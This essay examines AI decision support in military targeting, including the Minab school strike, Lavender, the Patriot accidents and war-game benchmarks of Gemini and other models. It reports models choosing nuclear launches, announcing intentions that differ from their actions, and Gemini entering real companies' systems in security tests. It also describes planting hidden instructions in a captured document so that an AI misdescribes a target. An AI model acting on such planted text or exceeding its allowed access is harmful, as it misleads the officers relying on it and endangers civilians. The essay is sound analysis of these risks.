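US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the British Tornado's two crew and the pilot of a US Navy jet. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, so the Patriot crews' trust in the machine was partly due to policy.

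The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, far longer than the ten seconds or less in ARI's account. It also found that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited what the operators knew about what was in the air. They therefore had little other evidence for judging the system's classification.

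The Patriot accidents are better evidence about weapons that fire in self-defence than about target files. A Patriot crew may be killed if it waits for proof, while a staff planning the next day's strike on a warehouse can usually wait for another image. But a targeting staff can also make acceptance the default, for example by approving every nomination that nobody objects to within an hour.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

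In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, described an Israeli system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but would miss a male civilian who had a militant's old phone.

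The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting to argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before an attack.

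If they are right, Lavender is a poor example of automation bias, though that is not much more reassuring. If commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, the officers were following a policy rather than trusting the machine too much, and more careful officers could not have fixed the problem without breaking their instructions. Because the sources contradict each other and there is no public audit of the system, we can't tell from this case how long people usually spent on a check or how many mistakes they caught.

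### What went wrong at Minab?

The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case, although the Pentagon has kept its own findings secret. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. Some other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

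The school building had once been part of the neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officers at US Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, though many observers had suspected AI, according to the Oman Observer's version of the story, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion that month.

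Bloomberg published a more complicated account in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Maven Smart System then included it among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the attack.

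Erfan (2026) relays more of Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes further than Bloomberg's reporting. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded these changes in 2019 in the note that never reached the people choosing targets. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it didn't.

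If that last detail is accurate, Minab involved an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning from the software as a sign that the record was sound. Kahn and her co-authors could not measure this kind of error, because participants in their experiment could only reconsider an answer after receiving advice. It may be more dangerous in a targeting cell than following wrong advice, because an officer who gets no warning has no claim to examine.

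The reports from March and September conflict less than they seem to. Officials correctly denied in March that AI had put the false label on the school, but Maven could still have passed the label on as a recommendation that staff trusted too much. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI moved faulty intelligence into decisions faster and left fewer chances to verify it.

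It is harder to know whether slower work would have saved the school. Without Maven, staff would have started from the same wrong record. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and a person with a few hours might have opened a recent satellite image and seen a playground. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems right, since satellite images had shown evidence against the label for eight years.

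None of these accounts establishes that a language model was involved in the strike on the school. Maven ran on Claude at the time, but it also contains conventional software that could have produced the recommendation. The reports disagree about Claude's general role. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but doesn't create targets directly. No source connects Gemini with the strike, which came two months before Google signed its classified deal.

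Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The feature could prevent another strike like Minab if it can reach the database that holds the contradicting note. It could also make omission errors more likely, because staff who expected warnings from Maven before it was designed to give them will rely on it even more now.

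The Pentagon has the evidence to settle much of this. KEYT, a California television station, reported in July that investigators had given their findings to Central Command in April, and that an official said the failures went back years. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to delay publishing the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had announced no release date by 23 October and doesn't appear to have released the report since. The report could confirm or overturn Bloomberg's account of what the staff expected from Maven.

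### How many reviewers would 1,000 targets need?

The first day of the Iran war involved about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. If one person spent 20 minutes reviewing each target, the reviews would take about 333 hours in total. Finishing them within the day would require 14 people working around the clock without a break, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. Having two people review each target separately would double the number of reviewers.

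The twenty-minute figure is an assumption. Twenty minutes might be enough to open a recent image, read two or three key reports and look for civilians nearby. It would not be enough to send a drone for another look, and reviewing a disputed target could take days.

Many of the targets probably did not have to go through the whole process on the first day, because regional commands keep databases of targets for their war plans. If people had already properly reviewed 700 of the 1,000, and each of those needed only a five-minute check for changes, the total would fall to about 158 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 20 people.

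But an earlier review only helps if someone does the five-minute check. Minab had been in US databases as a military site for years, so it may have looked like one of the safer entries on the list. The record was wrong because it was old, so a reviewer who took its age as a sign of reliability would have been mistaken.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists helped commanders make sure that targets were military sites, according to WBHM's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, but Hegseth cut their teams by 90 per cent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and Bloomberg reported that no specialist assessed the Minab site. One person reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would need more than eight 40-hour weeks.

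### The case for the software

People also make deadly targeting mistakes when AI plays little part. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other, in 2021, killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified them. Crootof argues that the Pentagon is responsible. If AI gets the blame, the Pentagon may replace software but keep the practices that allowed all three mistakes.

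Software could also give people more time for judgment. An analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between eight programs can use that time to check whether the warehouse is really a depot. A language model could search every report for signs that it isn't, while a person might lose focus after reading hundreds of them. Using 42 reviewers is also practical. That is about twice the size of the 20-person cell that the Army tested with Maven, but only about 2% of the 2,000-person operation the cell was compared with.

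This defence works only if the military uses the saved time for checking. On the first day of the Iran war, it seems to have used at least some of that time to strike more targets, after cutting the staff who checked for civilians. More strikes can mean more mistakes even when accuracy improves. People who get 2 per cent of 100 targets wrong make two mistakes, but if software helps them halve the error rate and strike 1,000 targets, they make ten.

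Commanders may have good reasons to strike quickly, such as destroying missile launchers before they fire. They then have to weigh the extra mistakes against the people the strikes protect. But they should make that trade knowingly, and the urgency of those strikes isn't a good reason to skip the check on a building that will still be there tomorrow.

### What makes a review real

A real review takes time, and the simplest way to protect that time is to limit planned strikes to the number that reviewers can properly check. At 20 minutes per target, ten people working eight hours each can review 240 targets a day. A commander who wants 1,000 can find more reviewers or wait, with exceptions for urgent threats. Without such a limit, pressure for more targets will shorten each review until the same reviewers can get through them all.

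The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the model or from the record it used. A current image of the Minab school would have qualified, unlike a second database that had copied the old label. It helps to look at that evidence first and write down a conclusion before opening the model's file, as the cadets effectively did with their planes. The reviewer then has her own view to defend, and any disagreement with the model gives her a reason to investigate.

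People who notice a problem need the power to act on it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three unnamed sources, that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If the sources are right, some people recognised the danger but couldn't stop the process. A reviewer should be able to take a target off the list until someone answers her objection. A commander could overrule her, but only in writing and under their own name.

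The last requirement is a record of what reviewers refuse, and why. An officer who has approved 1,000 files out of 1,000 may have an excellent model or may have stopped reading the files, and the approval rate can't show which. Airports test their screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they check. A targeting staff could do the same with false target files, as long as it removes every one before the list reaches a crew. If officers approve 15 out of 20 planted errors, their commander will learn, without a mistaken strike, that their review catches few errors.

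## How well do Gemini and similar models perform in military tests?

No public test covers the Pentagon's setup of Gemini on classified networks. The closest tests use commercial versions, and most measure a model's choices in a simulated war, such as which targets it strikes or whether it uses nuclear weapons. In one test, Gemini struck fewer civilian targets than two rival models. In nuclear scenarios, its choices varied so much with how researchers set up the question that no single figure describes them.

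These tests are weak evidence of how well Gemini does the work that reporters linked to it, because a model that never chooses to bomb a hospital may still misread a report and mistake a hospital for a barracks.

### Which Gemini, and which tasks?

On 27 April 2026, the day Google signed the classified deal, the Pentagon said it was adding Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash to GenAI.mil (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026). Users had already tried 3.1 Pro for several weeks as a preview (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). Google's Pro models are more capable, while its Flash models are faster and cheaper. Google has since released Gemini 4, so even the newest results below describe an older model. The public doesn't know which version runs on the classified networks.

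Researchers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* found that only about 2 per cent of benchmarking studies concern defence, and most of those cover cyberattacks and biosecurity. The Pentagon's AI office has published guidelines for testing models, but CSIS says they lack an active collection of benchmarks for military jobs. Officers therefore have no public figure for how often Gemini drops a warning from a report. The Air Force's planning trials don't provide one either, because they may not have involved Gemini.

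### Choosing targets in a simulated war

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues helped start this line of work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which language models played the leaders of invented countries. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted their method to test what models would attack.

In each of Drinkall's simulations, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air war. Each country could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, with five each on military targets (such as an airbase), civilian targets (such as a hospital or a refugee camp), and "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians (such as a bridge or a power station).

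Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian target as a breach of the law-of-war rule of distinction, but counted dual-use strikes separately because bombing a bridge that carries tanks may be lawful. Each model played 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
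|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About 1 in 6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About 1 in 3 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About 2 in 3 | 17.4 |

Gemini did best on every measure in the table, but only its lead over Llama on civilian strikes is too large to attribute to chance. It struck dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea.

All of Gemini's civilian strikes fell in about five of the 30 simulations. It averaged 0.90 strikes per simulation, or 27 in total, so those five had five or six each. If the six countries used all their actions, the strikes were about 0.4 per cent of Gemini's actions. Someone who checked 100 of those actions at random would have about a 70 per cent chance of finding no civilian strikes, and might reasonably conclude that the model was safe.

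Gemini's strikes on civilian and dual-use targets also became deadlier as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each of these targets an expected death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average toll of Gemini's strikes on them rose from about 12 in the first four turns to 23 in the last five. This is a reason for caution about agents that work through many steps by themselves, although any player has more reason to strike as a war escalates.

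Drinkall acknowledges that giving the models a list of options that was half strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the death tolls are rough. The study had no human comparison group, so we don't know how officers would have played. The models also ran whole countries rather than acting as advisers, and nobody could approve or reject a strike.

For targeting support, the biggest limitation of Drinkall's simulations is that the menu labelled every target correctly. A model that picked "civilian hospital" had been told what it was choosing, so Drinkall measured whether models will choose a protected target, not whether they can recognise one. At Minab, staff's records listed a school as a military site, so a model that scored perfectly in the simulations could still have recommended that strike.

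### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the best-known test of a newer Gemini. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. Both sides moved at the same time. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

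At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and threatened strategic strikes, the kind that destroy cities, in 76 per cent. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. The most any of them did to calm a crisis was to use less force.

Gemini was not the most aggressive model on most measures. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 79 per cent of its appearances, compared with 86 per cent for Claude and 64 per cent for GPT-5.2, and it made strategic threats least often. But it was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, doing so by the fourth turn of one game. It was also the hardest to predict, since its actions matched its announcements only half the time, while the other two models' did so more than 70 per cent of the time.

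Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but its unpredictability may come partly from the role he gave it, since his instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. According to its footnote, one of the quotations he uses to illustrate Gemini's unpredictability comes from a game in which Claude played that leader against another copy of itself. The role can't explain everything, because Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of turns, about twice as often as Claude, and GPT-5.2 never did.

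Gemini chose all-out war once, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike. The history podcast Harvest of Mars read out the instructions for that scenario, which included the sentence "The side that hesitates faces total annihilation" and a statement that success required nuclear action. A model that launches under those instructions is following them fairly closely. Gemini played only 14 sides across the tournament, so this single launch accounts for the entire 7 per cent rate of all-out war that Payne reports for it.

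### Did the games make the models escalate?

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the way Payne simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme, never a milder one. These replacements happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both of which Payne counts under GPT-5.2.

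The post also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. This is compatible with Payne's 95 per cent, which is the share of games with at least one such use. Headlines used the larger figure, and many readers probably took it to mean that the models nearly always recommended a nuclear strike.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They think the models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Leaders' private doubts rarely get into the training data. This explanation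 is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers a different explanation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Their players could also write any move, while Payne's had to pick from a list. League and Dawson say they ran each version too few times to tell which difference mattered.

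If they are right about goals, the models are less warlike by nature than Payne's headline figure suggests. But that wouldn't make them much safer for a military to use, because officers routinely set objectives, usually with a deadline, such as finding a way across a river by dawn on Thursday. Payne found that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit.

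### From 1.9 per cent to 100

Two studies from August 2026 put nuclear questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the version that reached GenAI.mil in April, and got very different answers.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and tested eight models on them. They varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state was in a crisis and the model had to choose between threatening or using nuclear weapons, threatening or using conventional force, and not escalating.

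Gemini chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model. It also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though only in 1.9 per cent of answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini was also the most consistent of the eight models, giving the same answer all five times to 72 per cent of these questions, compared with an average of 43 per cent for all the models.

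Gemini usually gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. Consistency is generally good in a tool, but it can hide a mistake, because an officer may take the repeated answer as confirmation. Two different answers would give her a reason to look more closely.

The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Across all the models, 31 per cent of answers involved threatening or using nuclear weapons when that country was North Korea, and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this may reflect real differences in policy. They had no answer key, because experts disagree about such questions, so nobody can say how many of Gemini's answers were wrong.

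*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested Gemini on a much simpler problem. In the last round of a game, Gemini advised the only country with nuclear weapons and chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Gemini launched every time its side was losing or level. It also launched in 53 per cent of the English runs in which its side was already certain to win and a launch achieved nothing.

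Touchent then asked the same question in other languages. Gemini's rate of needless launches fell to 13 per cent in Japanese and rose to 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Touchent suggests that models may launch less often when they reason in Japanese because its vocabulary reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. That doesn't explain why Gemini launched more often in French than in English. Each combination had only 30 runs, and another AI model translated the questions, so small differences in meaning may have affected the results.

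Both studies used English, so language can't explain the gap between them. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, that a launch would win immediately and that the enemy could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians. Touchent also presented the problem as an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

The two studies used nearly the same model and got rates of nuclear use from 1.9 to 100 per cent. Whoever writes Gemini's instructions on a classified network will therefore strongly influence its advice, and an officer who reads that advice may never see those instructions. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing every working system separately, because its instructions, documents and tools may change how the model behaves.

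### Missing and contradictory reports

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems closer to those that officers face. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names and had experts in military law mark the legal limits in each. To make the scenarios harder, they deleted 20 to 80 per cent of the tactical information in some versions and added false reports from seemingly credible sources in others. They also included legal dilemmas, such as an enemy who uses human shields.

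Of the nine models tested, the best commercial ones mostly followed the law, while small models designed to run on field equipment broke it in up to nearly 70 per cent of cases. Gemini runs in data centres, so the results for large commercial models are probably a better guide to how it would perform. Models broke the law less often when they had to write out their reasoning before answering, which the Pentagon could easily require.

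But performance fell sharply when information was missing. This is worrying because intelligence is almost always incomplete, and a good analyst says when there isn't enough evidence for an answer. Performance also fell sharply when Li and colleagues compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a common way to fit a model onto smaller hardware. They conclude that current models are not ready to act alone in combat. Advising an officer is less demanding, but only if the officer can recognize bad advice.

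Payne's games also provide some evidence of Gemini's judgment as an analyst, because the models had to forecast each other's moves. In the open-ended games, Gemini's forecasts were off by an average of 149 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2.

Payne gives two examples of Gemini failing to predict a nuclear attack. In one, it made a serious error by predicting an all-out conventional offensive when GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. In the other, Gemini wrote that its opponent's bluffs might be hiding a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. That forecast was better than the outcome suggests, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

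None of these studies measures whether Gemini keeps an interrogator's warning when it summarises forty reports, or how often it mistakes a school for a barracks in a satellite image. They also don't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, the answers a model gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. The Pentagon could test all three with old intelligence files, since it now knows the truth about many of the cases in them. It may have done so in secret.

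### Why a good average is not enough

Even an excellent score on such a test would leave a commander with three problems.

Dangerous cases are rare, so a high overall score can hide failures on them. If a test has 100 target files, and in two of them the building's use has changed since the last report, a model that always repeats the latest label will score 98 per cent but be wrong about both buildings where people needed its help. To find out how a model handles such cases, testers have to collect many of them on purpose and score them separately.

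Ruling out rare errors also takes a very large test. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 files, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 1 per cent, or ten mistakes in 1,000 targets. They need about 3,000 files without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. Models can also do things that testers never planned for. In September 2026, The Indian Express reported that Gemini had entered three real companies' systems during security tests, and the AI Now Institute relays similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

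An enemy trying to deceive the model makes this worse. Benchmark questions stay the same, but an enemy can try different tricks and repeat whatever works. If Gemini tends to treat a claim as true when it appears in three reports, the enemy can plant it in three places. He might also hide a sentence in a captured document instructing any AI that processes it to describe the warehouse as empty. A weakness that affects one file in 1,000 during testing could then affect every file about his ammunition depots. WARBENCH's contradictory reports are a start, but a better test would pay people to try repeatedly to fool the model.

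The third problem is that the Pentagon may be using a different model from the one researchers tested, because Google has agreed to adjust Gemini's filters on request. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3 per cent. FitzGerald and his co-authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if its rivals look unhelpful. They also chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so the rates for ordinary military work should be lower.

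Still, if Google loosens the filters, Gemini will answer many questions about weapons and violence that it now refuses. Wrong answers to these questions are the most likely to kill someone, and public tests of the commercial version can't measure how good the answers are. Only people with access to the adjusted model can test it, and they would have to do so after Google changes the filters and again each time the Pentagon installs a new version.
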